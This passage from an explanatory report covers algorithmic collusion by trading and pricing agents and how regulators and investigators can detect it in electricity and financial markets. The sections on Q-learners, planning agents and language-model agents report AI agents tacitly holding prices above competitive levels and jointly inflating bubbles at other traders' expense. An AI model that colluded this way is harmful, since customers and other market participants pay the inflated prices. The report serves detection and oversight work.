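| Both act as a cartel | 125 each | 50 cents | $62.50 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 188 for the cheat, 125 for the other | 63 cents | $70.31 for the cheat, $46.88 for the other |

Collusion here means ordering less, which harms other participants because the price then reflects less of what the speculators know. If the punishment for cheating were permanent competition, the earlier repeated-game condition would require a discount factor of at least (70.31 − 62.50) / (70.31 − 55.56), or about 0.53. Dou and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95.

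Each agent chose among 15 order sizes based on the last round's price and asset value and the current asset value. It received no information about how many rivals it had or what they had ordered. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions of each experiment and stopped a session only when no agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

### Punishment through the price

When noise trading was light, the two agents reached a profit index of about 0.75. Their profits were only about 10 per cent above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel in this market earns 12.5 per cent more than two competitors. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a monopoly earns about 51 per cent more than competing firms do. A high index can therefore represent a gain that an investigator would struggle to see in a firm's trading profits.

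The agents held their orders down with what economists call a *price-trigger strategy*. Each speculator trades cautiously as long as the price stays near the level that cautious trading would produce. After good news, the trigger price in the theoretical version is

expected price + ω × (price impact of one unit) × (standard deviation of noise orders)

where ω sets how large a surprise the speculators tolerate. If the price goes above the trigger, they may switch to competitive trading for a few rounds. After bad news, the rule works in reverse.

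Q-learners arrive at this outcome without any concept of a cartel. Early in training, both agents order mostly at random, and large orders earn the most against a rival like that. As exploration fades, both agents therefore place large orders. These now do badly, and their values in the table gradually fall until small orders have the higher value in the rows where the last price moved only moderately with the news. When both agents place small orders, the price keeps moving moderately, which returns them to the same rows and raises the value of small orders further. In the rows that follow a strong price move, large orders are still the best choice, so the agents go back to them. This works as a punishment, although each agent has learned only which order tends to be profitable after which price.

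Dou and colleagues tested this by adding a surprise noise order that moved the price against the trained agents. An order 0.25 per cent the size of an agent's usual order did not change what the agents did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made them trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, and somewhat more aggressively in the round after that. The agents were punishing each other for a price move that neither had caused, and the similar response to all three orders is characteristic of a trigger.

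In another test, the researchers forced one agent to place a larger order for one round. That agent earned more and its rival lost money, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The most convincing evidence came from retraining the agents without access to the last round's price, after which this punishment disappeared and the profit index fell to zero.

The study also plots the agents' responses beside those of the theoretical strategy, and the curves look very similar. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dou and colleagues chose the length of the punishment, the trigger level and the probability of punishment to match the simulation. Noise orders in the low-noise market also have a standard deviation of only 0.1 units, while the speculators typically order about 100. The trigger mechanism remained dominant up to a standard deviation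 of roughly 3 units.

### A mistake the agents share

Heavy noise broke down the trigger strategy, since an agent could no longer tell a rival's order from a random one, but it did not have the expected effect of restoring competition. With noise orders about as large as the speculators' own, each agent still earned an average of about 54 per round, the same as in the quiet market.

The high profits came from a bias in how the agents learn. Suppose a small order reliably earns 50, while a large one earns either 155 or −45 with equal probability, for an average of 55. If an agent has a learning rate of 0.01, its estimate for the large order keeps fluctuating around 55, with a standard deviation of about 7. When a lucky run lifts the estimate to 65, the agent keeps placing large orders, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. But when an unlucky run lowers it to 48, the agent switches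 to the small order and stops getting the results that would correct the mistake. It still tries the large order occasionally at random, but each try closes on average only 1 per cent of the gap between its estimate and 55, and these tries become rarer as training goes on.

Noise affects large orders most, so the agents tend to give up on them too early. Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning*. If only one speculator made this mistake, its rival would benefit, but when both make it, the price moves less against them and both earn more than they would by competing. The researchers call this outcome "artificial stupidity" and the trigger strategy "artificial intelligence".

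The two mechanisms look quite different when one agent is forced to deviate. In both the quiet and noisy markets, the agent that had to place a larger order earned more that round at its rival's expense. In the noisy market, it returned to its usual order in the next round, and the rival never reacted.

The two mechanisms also respond differently to changes in the market and in training. More noise weakens the trigger mechanism and strengthens over-pruning, so the profit index falls and then rises as noise increases. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased profits under the trigger mechanism and made almost no difference under over-pruning. Adding speculators eventually reduced the index in both cases. Goldstein describes collusion as appearing at low and high noise but not in between, while the 2025 paper finds significant profits above the competitive level regardless of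 the amount of noise. Both accounts refer to the same chart, and the effect is best regarded as weaker, rather than absent, at intermediate noise.

When there are few insensitive investors (5 units per dollar instead of 500), the market maker concentrates on estimating the asset's true value. Speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and the price carries too little information about their orders for a trigger to work. Dou and colleagues found only over-pruning in that market, even when noise was low.

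In the quiet market, the insensitive investors lost about 108 per round to the two agents combined. Competing speculators would have taken about nine tenths of that, so collusion accounted for only about a tenth. In the noisy market, the insensitive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. With still more noise, the insensitive investors made a profit of about 16, and the noise traders' losses funded both that profit and the agents' profits. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the same group always bears the loss.

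Limiting what agents can remember is the obvious remedy for price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler agents may over-prune more. If so, the limit would replace one cause of uncompetitive trading with another.

### Whether a learning failure counts as collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objected to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in their paper, and asked how there could be a secret agreement when the abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define a collusive outcome by behaviour. The agents must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating.

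Brown is right that this sense of "collusion" is broader than the ordinary one, but his objection is weak for the quiet market, where agents do punish aggressive trading. It is stronger for the noisy market, where the trained agents ignore each other and their behaviour is closer to herding on a shared mistake. Dou and colleagues concede that this mechanism might not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology, but argue that it harms liquidity and price accuracy in much the same way.

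Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin had raised a similar doubt in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), which simulated simple learning agents that buy and store energy, with an application to batteries. A battery owner earns the price gap between cheap and expensive hours, and each unit of energy it shifts between them narrows that gap. Suppose the gap starts at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and shrinks by 20 cents for each MWh that two owners shift. If they compete, each shifts 100 MWh, the gap falls to $20 and each earns $2,000. If each shifts only 75 MWh, the gap falls to $30 and each earns $2,250. Customers then save less, and the batteries appear to be colluding.

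The agents in Abada and Lambin's study quickly learned this kind of restraint without communicating. Abada and Lambin argued that it could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, so they called the outcomes "seemingly" collusive. They also found that a regulator could improve market outcomes by intervening while the agents were learning.

Dou and colleagues reply that earlier findings of high profits without punishment, including Abada and Lambin's, depend largely on restricting what the algorithms can do. Their agents can respond to past prices, and random exploration alone makes them try each order size about 1.3 million times on average. Over-pruning still appears in noisy markets, so it is hard to attribute the bias to too little training, although a Q-table with a fixed learning rate is a crude learner by current standards.

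The important difference for detection is whether a firm could gain by changing its agent on its own. It could not if a credible punishment keeps the agent from trading more, but it could if the agent trades too little because it explored poorly, since that error loses the firm money and can be fixed without anyone else's cooperation. If a competent firm leaves such an error in place for years, an investigator should ask why.

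### How far the results depend on the set-up

These agents need more training than any firm would allow with real money. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would be several years of five-minute auctions. Dou and colleagues' sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At 105,120 auctions a year, the shortest of these would take 190 years.

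Dou and colleagues answer that firms do not need to, because hedge funds often train agents in simulated markets before using them. One of their experiments took at most about six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores. But in the experiments, the agents that end up trading together also learned together. A real firm would train its agent against its own guess at what rivals do, and the agent would then meet programs it had never encountered.

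In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took pricing agents that had learned to collude and tested them outside their training setting. Collusion consistently broke down and the agents priced competitively, because they had overfitted to particular rivals. Restricting the agents' strategies limited this overfitting and allowed collusion to survive the change. An investigator should therefore pay attention to anything that makes rival agents more alike or lets them adapt to each other, such as a common supplier, a shared simulator or continued learning after deployment.

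Traders who use similar software may also end up with the same learning bias. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported in an account of an earlier draft that traders' biases become alike because they build their agents on shared foundational models. The experiments show only that agents running the same basic algorithm make the same mistake. Dou and colleagues also gave the speculators different learning rates and report that their results hold across a reasonable range of rates. All of these agents were still Q-learners, so the results don't show what would happen if one firm used Q-learning and its rival used a very different algorithm.

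The rules of the market matter as well. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, studied public procurement auctions, in which the lowest bidder wins the contract. Each simulated firm chooses between a fair bid and a higher, collusive one. With a contract worth v and a firm's market strength β between 0 and 1, the fair bid is

(1 − β) × v

and the collusive bid is the same figure multiplied by a number above 1. For a contract worth $100 and two equally strong firms, the fair bid is $50, and a 20 per cent increase would make the collusive bid $60. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone earns more if all the firms bid high than if all bid fairly, but a firm that bids high while any rival bids fairly does worse than it would have done by bidding fairly too.

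Sadoune and colleagues trained several kinds of current reinforcement-learning agents on repeated versions of this game. They found the lowest-bid rule generally resilient to tacit coordination that nobody had designed in. Any coordination that occurred depended heavily on self-reinforcing trends.

This is encouraging for procurement, but it does not carry over easily to electricity. Where every accepted plant receives the same clearing price, an owner may risk little or nothing by offering part of its output at a high price, as in the earlier example of three plants that each held back 10 MW. An agent that tries high offers in such a market is penalized much less than one that loses a whole contract. The procurement model also has only two possible bids and firms that know each other's positions, so it cannot show whether agents would raise prices by small amounts.

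### Agents that plan

A basic Q-learner reacts to what happened last. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes experiments on agents with an explicit planning module that predicts how current trades will change later opportunities. The simulated market also contains positive-feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs who have too little capital to correct every mispricing.

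When feedback trading was strong, the planning agents learned to create bubbles together without communicating. For example, if news raises an asset's value from $100 to $102, the agents buy until the price reaches $103. Feedback traders then buy too, pushing it to $106, and the agents sell to them before it falls back to $102. The agents could also push a price below the asset's value and buy back cheaply.

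This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price is at $106, each agent gains by selling before the other, so the original plan no longer suits either of them. Deviations are also hard to punish if no large bubble forms. Dou reports that the agents overcame these obstacles with compounded price triggers, a more elaborate version of the strategy from the quiet market.

In market data, this would look like several agents buying more than the news justifies, other traders following, and the same agents then selling as the price rises. That pattern alone proves little, because independent momentum traders who all sell when a rally fades could produce something similar. Evidence of coordination would have to come from how one agent's trades depend on another's.

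Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents avoid a problem with experiments on people, who may act differently in a laboratory, because the agents cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is reasonable for a Q-learner, which has only a table of numbers, but it does not make the simulated market realistic. The researchers specified how the feedback traders in the simulation behaved, whereas a real fund that had lost money in several bubbles would probably change its strategy. By July 2025, the American Economic Review had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the collusion paper, and in 2026 Goldstein still described both papers as work in progress.

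### Language-model agents

The objection about long training largely does not apply to language models, which already know a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested pricing agents based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received the recent history of prices and profits, and notes it had written to itself in earlier rounds. Over 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours in five-minute auctions, pairs of agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level.

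The wording of the instructions substantially affected the prices agents set. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximise its owner's long-run profit. One also included the statement that pricing below a competitor usually brings more sales. Agents given that prompt charged less than the others, though still more than the competitive price. The owner of either agent could truthfully say that the instructions never mentioned coordination.

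Fish and colleagues analysed the agents' written plans and found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. This resembles the logic of punishment, but an agent that expects a price war may keep its price high even if its rival would never retaliate. Forcing one agent to cut its price can show whether its rival responds. The reasons an agent writes down are also not always what caused its choice. The results extended to auctions, which makes them more relevant to electricity markets than results from a shop-pricing game alone.

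*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) later tested language-model sellers in a setting closer to an exchange, a simulated market where buyers and sellers trade continuously. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, and some models were more prone to collusion than others. Pressures such as oversight and urgent messages from people in authority also affected collusion. In other simulations, agents have written openly about fixing prices. Such messages make collusion easier to detect, but they also make these cases less like the silent coordination that Calvano and colleagues found.

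Language models do not always coordinate more readily than simpler learners. The working paper *Ex Machina* compares the two in a game where investors decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund before others do. Q-learning investors coordinated but tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors behaved more as economic theory predicts, but their differing beliefs weakened coordination. The game involves withdrawals rather than prices, so it is indirect evidence about collusion, but it suggests that a detector built around one kind of agent could miss the behaviour of another.

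GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 are several generations old, and newer ones can plan over much longer periods. That might make them better at sustaining high prices, but it might also make them better at spotting when undercutting would be profitable, or more likely to recognise collusion and refuse to take part. Results for one model and prompt are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave after a firm changes either.

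### The traces

| Mechanism | Trace in orders and prices | Trace in the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by price trigger | Restrained orders most of the time, then about two rounds of aggressive trading after a price move too large for the news | The restraint disappears if agents are trained without the last price, and weakens if the discount factor is low |
| Shared learning bias | Restrained orders in every round, with no reaction when a rival trades more | The agent undervalues large orders and could earn more by placing them |
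| Jointly planned bubble | Agents buy beyond what the news justifies, feedback traders follow, and the agents sell to them | A planning module values present trades for their effect on later prices |
| Avoidance of price wars by language models | Prices rise above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds and shift when the prompt changes | Written plans mention the risk of a price war |

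## Assembling the data and working out the competitive price

An investigator of a real market, unlike a researcher running a simulation, has to estimate the competitive price from records held by several organisations. The estimate matters because most signs of coordination are choices that look odd only at certain costs. For example, an offer of €71 per megawatt-hour (MWh) is ordinary from a plant that costs €70 per MWh to run but strange from one that costs €50.

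### The records and who holds them

The most important record is the full history of offers and orders, including who submitted each one, for which plant, at what price and quantity, and the exact time of each change or cancellation. Completed trades alone are not enough, as a Spanish case shows. *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published by ACER, the EU agency that monitors wholesale energy trading, reports that Spain's regulator penalised three companies in 2024 for using bots to flood the intraday market with orders. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and did not meet the exchange's requirements. The aim was to slow the exchange's system so that the companies' real sell orders would be first in the queue when extra capacity to France opened. The decisions were open to appeal.

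Data on completed trades would have shown only some profitable sales. The three companies behaved alike during the same months of 2022, but each could gain a better place in the queue by acting alone, so their similar behavior is not evidence of coordination.

| Data | Who holds it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and orders, with times | The exchange or market operator, which passes copies to regulators | Anonymous orders in an order book, but often only the result of a sealed auction |
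| Running costs | The plant's owner | Fuel and carbon prices, which allow an estimate |
| Outages | The owner and the grid operator | In the EU, outages likely to move prices, which firms must publish |
| Grid constraints | The grid operator | Limits and flows, in varying detail |
| Forecasts | The grid operator, and each firm for those it makes or buys | The grid operator's forecasts |
| Forward contracts | The firm and its trading partners | Very little |
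| Ownership | Company registers and the regulator's register of traders | The legal owner, but not always who decides the bids |
| Software supplier | The firm and the supplier | Press releases and client lists |

A market operator has the most detailed view of its own market. *Spanish Electricity Wholesale Market Analysis about the use of manipulation practice types* (Dupuis, 2022) describes monitoring tools built inside OMIE, the exchange for Spain and Portugal. One week of continuous intraday trading in November 2021 contained about 266,000 offers and 61,000 transactions. The measures included the share of each firm's offers that led to a trade, its net result over a period, and whether it was active on both sides of the order book. OMIE could calculate all of these without knowing what any plant costs to run.

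Europe's power exchanges pool their intraday orders in a shared matching system. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/256* (2026), an individual exchange doesn't always have the information this system generates.

Regulators can combine data from all the exchanges. ACER collects more than 80 million records a day, looks for suspicious behaviour and notifies national regulators, who do most of the investigating. It sent 25 notifications in the year to March 2026. The European Commission says effective oversight needs data on transactions and orders, the settlement of imbalances, and the capacity and use of plants and networks. That list does not include running costs, so even a regulator usually has to estimate or request them.

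The regulators' records also have gaps. In the first quarter of 2026, 18 of the companies that submit data on behalf of traders filed 48 reports of problems, most often because they could send data but not meet every requirement, such as completeness or accuracy. An investigator should check for missing records first, because a lost batch of offers can make it look as if a firm chose not to compete.

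Outsiders such as academics and journalists can estimate the competitive price and find unusual hours, but they can rarely tell whose software produced a bid. Several American market operators publish individual offers some months later, with codes in place of the firms' names. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) envisages that ACER will release trade data for research once the data are no longer commercially sensitive.

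### Reporting duties for trading algorithms

That 2024 law amended REMIT, the EU's main regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets, and added rules on algorithmic trading. It defines this as trading in which an algorithm sets order parameters, such as timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A firm that trades this way must notify ACER and the national regulator where it is registered. The national regulator can ask the firm to describe its strategies, the limits on its trading system, its main risk controls and its testing. The firm must keep records of these for five years. The list does not mention source code, model weights or prompts, so an authority's access to those depends on its other legal powers.

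According to ACER, only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants had declared that they use algorithmic trading, although automated systems accounted for 70 per cent of the volume on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, in 2024. ACER reasonably suspects that many firms have failed to report their algorithmic trading. But these figures exaggerate the shortfall, because only 2,812 participants traded on organised markets in the first quarter of 2026, and a few large firms could account for much of the automated volume.

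ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) explains that firms must declare algorithms they built themselves, algorithms from outside vendors, and exchange tools that keep managing an order after it is submitted. They do not have to declare *signal generators*, which suggest trades to a person who decides whether to make them. If traders at two rival firms nearly always accept the same vendor's suggestions, the vendor could coordinate their prices without either firm appearing on the register.

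From 29 October 2027, reports on standard electricity and gas contracts will include a code identifying the algorithm that placed or concluded the transaction. Investigators will then be able to follow one algorithm's orders over time instead of inferring from patterns which orders belong together. Other new duties start in stages until July 2028, according to ACER's (2026) presentation of the rules. The most useful of these for detecting coordination requires larger firms to report their positions for the coming 18 months, which helps show how much a generator still stands to gain from a high auction price. ACER already receives orders and trades in standard contracts within two working days, and details of other contracts within ten.

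Shares, and energy futures that count as financial instruments, come under separate EU laws. iason's *Algorithmic Trading* (2026) lists the main ones as two laws on markets in financial instruments (MiFID II and MiFIR), their technical standards, and the Market Abuse Regulation. MiFID II requires firms to notify regulators of algorithmic trading, and high-frequency traders must keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancellations. Since 2018, MiFIR transaction reports have identified the algorithm behind each investment decision and the one that executed it. Energy regulators will not have this information until 2027.

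Under the financial rules, each firm assigns its own algorithm codes, so two firms that use the same vendor's algorithm report different codes. If the energy codes work the same way, they will show which orders came from one firm's algorithm but not which firms share a vendor.

The split between energy and financial regulation can also hide an agent's motive for withholding power. The agent might lose money in the auction but earn more on futures whose value rises with the auction price. The European Commission's 2026 rules therefore have ACER collect details of energy derivatives that firms have already reported under the financial rules. Energy and financial regulators meet every year to discuss enforcement. Manipulation through algorithmic trading was one of their main topics in November 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Algorithmic Trading Tops The Agenda Of The Financial And Energy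 Regulators’ Forum* (2025).

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, advises firms to keep evidence that they have tested an AI system for potential breaches of competition law (*Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, 2026). This is good practice rather than a new legal duty, but a firm that follows it will have test records for an investigator to read.

### Finding out who controls a bid

The name on a trading account does not always show who chose the price. Under *direct electronic access*, an exchange member lets another company send orders under the member's trading code, so one code can cover several independent traders. The member has to declare that it provides this access, and the companies that use it should register as market participants themselves. ACER has found firms reporting this information incorrectly, including by confusing direct electronic access with trading on another company's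 behalf. The difference matters because a company that trades for several plant owners can make the decisions for all their plants.

In ACER's view, a firm that submits its own orders through rented online software is not using another person's access, since nobody else is involved in the trade. That is a sensible reading of the law, but it means the software company won't appear in the register of access arrangements.

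An investigator can record four names for each offer: the owner of the plant, the holder of the trading account, whoever can set the agent's limits or override its bids, and the software supplier. The investigator can usually identify the third from contracts and user permissions. If several sellers use the same software supplier, the investigator also has to find out what data the supplier's program receives and what it maximises. If it maximises the sellers' joint profit, the investigator should treat them as one seller.

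Technical traces can help when the contracts are unclear. Exchanges can usually tell which connection an order came through. If five firms' orders stop in the same second and resume together an hour later, the firms probably share a service that failed. That service might be an optimiser that picks their bids, or only the data centre where their separate programs run.

### The competitive price and what one firm can do to it

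With the data in place, the investigator can estimate what the price would have been if every firm had offered at its marginal cost. For a gas plant, this is roughly

running cost = (fuel price + emissions per MWh of fuel × carbon price) / efficiency + other variable costs.

If gas costs €15 per MWh of heat and burning that much emits 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a carbon price of €45 a tonne adds €9, for a total of €24. A plant that turns half of the heat into electricity therefore spends €48 on gas and carbon per MWh of electricity. Other costs of €2 bring its running cost to €50 per MWh.

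Suppose demand in one hour is 800 MW. Many small, separately owned wind farms together offer 500 MW at €5. Firm B has a 400 MW plant with a running cost of €30, and firm C has a 320 MW plant with a running cost of €50. If everyone offers at cost, the wind farms supply 500 MW and B supplies the other 300, so the competitive price is €30 and C sells nothing.

A real market also has network limits and plants that cannot change output quickly. To allow for these, the investigator can rerun the operator's auction program, such as the offline copy sold in Australia, with estimated costs in place of the offers. Europe's common day-ahead program took about 17 minutes to solve one day's auction when Dupuis described it in 2022, so rerunning a year one day after another would take a little over four days.

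If the observed price is €48 and the competitive price is €30, the markup (the gap as a share of the competitive price) is (48 − 30) / 30, or 60 per cent. Some studies divide by the observed price instead, which gives 37.5 per cent, so markups from different studies may not be comparable.

B can produce a 60 per cent markup alone, so the markup is not strong evidence of coordination. If C offers at its cost of €50, B can offer at €48, still sell 300 MW and earn €5,400 an hour instead of nothing. At just under €50, it would earn almost €6,000. Above €50, C would take the whole 300 MW. Any price between €30 and €50 is therefore consistent with B pursuing its own profit while C competes. Such a price also doesn't show that B did anything unusual, because a plant must sometimes earn more than its running cost to pay for its construction.

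The *residual supply index* measures whether the market could do without a particular firm:

(total capacity − the firm's capacity) / demand.

Total capacity is 1,220 MW, so B's index is 820 / 800, or 1.025, and C's is 900 / 800, or 1.125. A firm with an index below 1 is *pivotal*, meaning customers can't get all the power they want without it. Analysts often treat anything below about 1.1 as a warning.

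Neither B nor C is pivotal here, yet B can raise the price by two thirds, because the index counts C's capacity as a replacement for B's even though it costs €20 more. *Market Manipulation in Stock and Power Markets* (Hao, Vand and colleagues, 2023) sorts 15 indicators for electricity into measures of market power, conduct and performance. The residual supply index measures market power, or what a firm could do, and the markup measures performance, or how prices turned out. Coordination is conduct, so an investigator also has to look at the offers.

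The two firms' joint index is only 500 / 800, or 0.625. Together they could set almost any price up to the market's cap, because customers in this example use 800 MW whatever the price. This also makes the profit index from the simulations hard to apply here, because that index requires a monopoly profit, which only the cap would limit. If one optimiser maximised the joint profit of both plants, 0.625 would be the right figure for assessing its market power.

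### An offer that needs an explanation

Now suppose B offers at €70 and C at €71. B again sells 300 MW, the price is €70, the markup is 133 per cent, and B earns €12,000 an hour. Given C's offer, B's offer is close to the best it could make, since B could gain only by raising its offer to just below €71.

C's bid of €71 is puzzling because C sells nothing at that price. At €69, it would have replaced B, sold 300 MW and earned (69 − 50) × 300, or €5,700. This is C's *regret* for the hour, the extra profit it would have made with a different bid if B's bid had stayed the same.

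Any profit C's owner makes elsewhere from the high price is too small to explain C's restraint. Even if the owner had all 500 MW of wind, cutting the price from €70 to €69 would cost it only €500 on that output. The restraint could still make sense if the owner expected undercutting to start a price war, or if B let C have the sales at other times. An investigator would therefore check whether the two firms take turns. If C never sells anything and receives nothing in return, a mistake in its software becomes more likely than coordination.

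An optimiser maximising the joint profit of both plants could make the same offers. B produces power for €20 less than C, so the optimiser would run B and price C slightly too high to be called on. C's owner could then be compensated through fees or a share of the profit. The investigator needs to know who controls the bids before deciding whether this is coordination between two agents or one agent with two plants.

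### Innocent explanations

C may have to pay to start its plant. If each start costs €12,600 and C expects to run at 300 MW for two hours, the start adds €21 to the cost of each MWh, so C needs exactly €71 to break even. This explanation depends on how long the high price was likely to last. Over 12 hours the same start would add only €3.50, and an offer of €71 would again be far above cost.

A small outage can give B power over the price. If a fault cuts the output of C's plant by 40 MW, C and the wind farms can together supply only 780 MW, and customers need 20 MW from B whatever it charges. B earns more by selling 20 MW at any price above €330 than by selling 300 MW at just under €50, so a markup of more than 1,000 per cent could appear without any coordination. The investigator should compare the published outage with the plant's metered output and maintenance records, because a firm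 can also hold back supply by reporting a false outage.

Scarcity can also push prices above every plant's running cost. If demand were 1,250 MW, the 1,220 MW of plants could not meet it, and in a competitive market the price would rise until some customers used less. A benchmark of €50 would then be far too low. When demand is 800 MW there is plenty of spare capacity, but C might already have sold 300 MW to the grid operator as reserve, leaving only 20 MW to offer here. Undercutting B would then earn C €400 rather than €5,700, because B would still set the price at €70.

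If C were a reservoir or a battery, its main cost would be the sale it gives up later. Suppose it has enough stored energy for one more hour at full output and expects a price of €71 that evening. An offer of €71 now would then equal its cost. The investigator should use the forecast C had when it made the offer, since the actual evening price may have been different. But if B and C also coordinate in the evening, the evening price C expects is itself too high, and using it as C's cost would hide the coordination in both periods.

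Congestion can prevent C from making the sale. If the line from its plant could carry only 100 MW, C could earn at most €2,000 by undercutting B, and customers would need B for the other 200 MW. Even if C offered at cost, B would earn €8,000 by offering at €70, more than the €6,000 it could make by staying under €50. The high price would not require coordination, but C's failure to sell its 100 MW would still need an explanation.

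### An error of €10 in C's cost

All of these estimates have errors, some of which matter much more than others. The €50 estimate for C assumed that its gas plant converts half of the heat into electricity. If the plant is ageing and converts only 41 per cent, its cost is about €60. An error of €5 in the gas price would have the same effect.

C is not running at the competitive price, so a mistake about its cost leaves the benchmark at €30 and the markups unchanged. It does change how high B can push the price alone, and how much C gives up by failing to undercut B by €1:

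| C's true cost | B's limit when acting alone | C gives up if B offers at €58 | C gives up if B offers at €70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | just under €40 | €5,100 an hour | €8,700 an hour |
| €50 | just under €50 | €2,100 an hour | €5,700 an hour |
| €60 | just under €60 | nothing | €2,700 an hour |

At €58, the conclusion depends on the error in the estimate of C's cost. If C's cost is €50, it appears to be passing up a profit, but if its true cost is €60, it is right to stay out, and B has reached €58 alone. The earlier price of €48 would become suspicious if C's true cost were €40, because C could then undercut B and earn €2,100. At €70, C gives up a profit in every row. The investigator would have to have underestimated C's cost by €19 for this profit to disappear.

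An error in B's cost, by contrast, changes the markup but not the amount C gives up. If B's true cost is €40, the competitive price is also €40, and the markup at €48 falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. C would still give up €5,700 by not undercutting an offer of €70. The best evidence of coordination in this example therefore depends on the costs of C, the firm that stayed out, and an investigator looking only at the markup might never check them.

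Errors in quantity can make the benchmark jump. If the wind farms deliver 390 MW instead of 500, B's full capacity is no longer enough, C has to supply the last 10 MW, and the competitive price rises from €30 to €50. The investigator should use actual wind output to estimate what customers overpaid, but judge an agent's choice using the forecast available when it made its offer.

More data will not necessarily remove these errors. Random errors in hourly wind forecasts tend to average out over a year, but a wrong figure for C's efficiency distorts every hour in the same direction. C's fuel bills, or its offers from before the firms adopted their agents, are a safer check on its cost than its recent offers. A competing plant should offer close to its cost, but if the agents have been coordinating for months, the recent offers are already too high. If the cost is still uncertain, the investigator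 can repeat the calculation over the plausible range of costs and report that C gave up between €2,700 and €8,700.

### The competitive spread on an exchange

Market makers have no fuel costs, so an order book needs a different benchmark. A market maker pays fees, risks a loss on the shares it holds, and loses money to traders who know more than it does. Suppose it sells a share for $10.02 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $10.00. The customer has paid two cents above the midpoint, but if the midpoint has risen to $10.015 five minutes later, the market maker's gain is only half a cent.

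The investigator can average this gain over many trades and compare it with the market maker's fees and a reasonable return for risk. If the average is close to those costs, the spread is competitive even if it looks wide. If the average stays well above them for months and none of the market makers narrows its quotes to win more trades, their restraint needs an explanation, as C's did. The result depends partly on how long after the trade the price is measured. After one second, the price may not yet reflect what the customer knew, while after an hour, unrelated news may have moved it much more than the trade did.

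## Screening bids, orders and prices for joint behaviour

To work out what every plant should have offered in every hour, investigators need cost data, which they often have to request firm by firm. A *screen* is a statistical test, usually on bids and prices alone, that picks out the firms and hours worth that effort. *Detecting Cartels* describes screening as a form of triage that comes before verification and prosecution.

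Electricity market monitors mostly look for unilateral market power. The review *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2023) says that screening for collusion in these markets has received relatively little attention. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites this review but says that regulators routinely apply collusion screens to electricity bids.

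### Prices that vary too little

Cartels often hold prices steady, so the simplest screen looks for a fall in variation. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation:

standard deviation of prices / mean price.

If daily prices change from €40, €50, €60, €45 and €55 to €69, €70, €71, €70 and €70, the coefficient of variation falls from 0.14 to 0.009 while the mean rises from €50 to €70. Brown and colleagues review a study of Brazilian petrol markets in which this measure and the standard deviation were the best predictors of collusion.

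In auctions with one winner, the gaps between bids can also help detect a cartel. The cartel's chosen winner has to bid safely below the other members, who only have to lose. If the bids are 100, 110, 112 and 114, the gap between the lowest two is 10 and the average gap between adjacent bids is 4.7, so the ratio is 2.1. For bids of 100, 103, 107 and 110, the ratio is 0.9. This ratio and the coefficient of variation worked best for detecting Swiss procurement cartels.

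The best-known screen of this kind on an exchange examined Nasdaq in the 1990s, when shares traded in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that market makers avoided quoting odd eighths. If nobody quotes an odd eighth, the spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents, twice the 12.5-cent minimum.

Low variation in prices or bids is a poor indicator of collusion in electricity markets. Prices can be steady because the same gas plant sets them every hour, and fierce competition can also produce identical prices for an identical product. Colluding firms may also submit very different bids. In some of the theoretical models that Brown and colleagues describe, one firm sets a high price while the other offers a low one, and the two swap roles over time. The low offer discourages the firm setting the price from undercutting, because it would have to cut its price drastically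 to sell more.

A screen for that arrangement would instead look for market shares that alternate or stay improbably stable. In 2012 the Italian authorities fined three generators that had taken turns winning contracts to support the grid's voltage in Campania. But plants can take turns for innocent reasons, such as maintenance.

*A Market Screening Model for Price Inconstancies* screened German electricity prices for patterns in how they changed and concluded that suppliers appeared to control the price during several phases between 2001 and 2011. A screen that uses only the market price cannot distinguish control by one supplier from joint control by several.

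### Correlated bids and common causes

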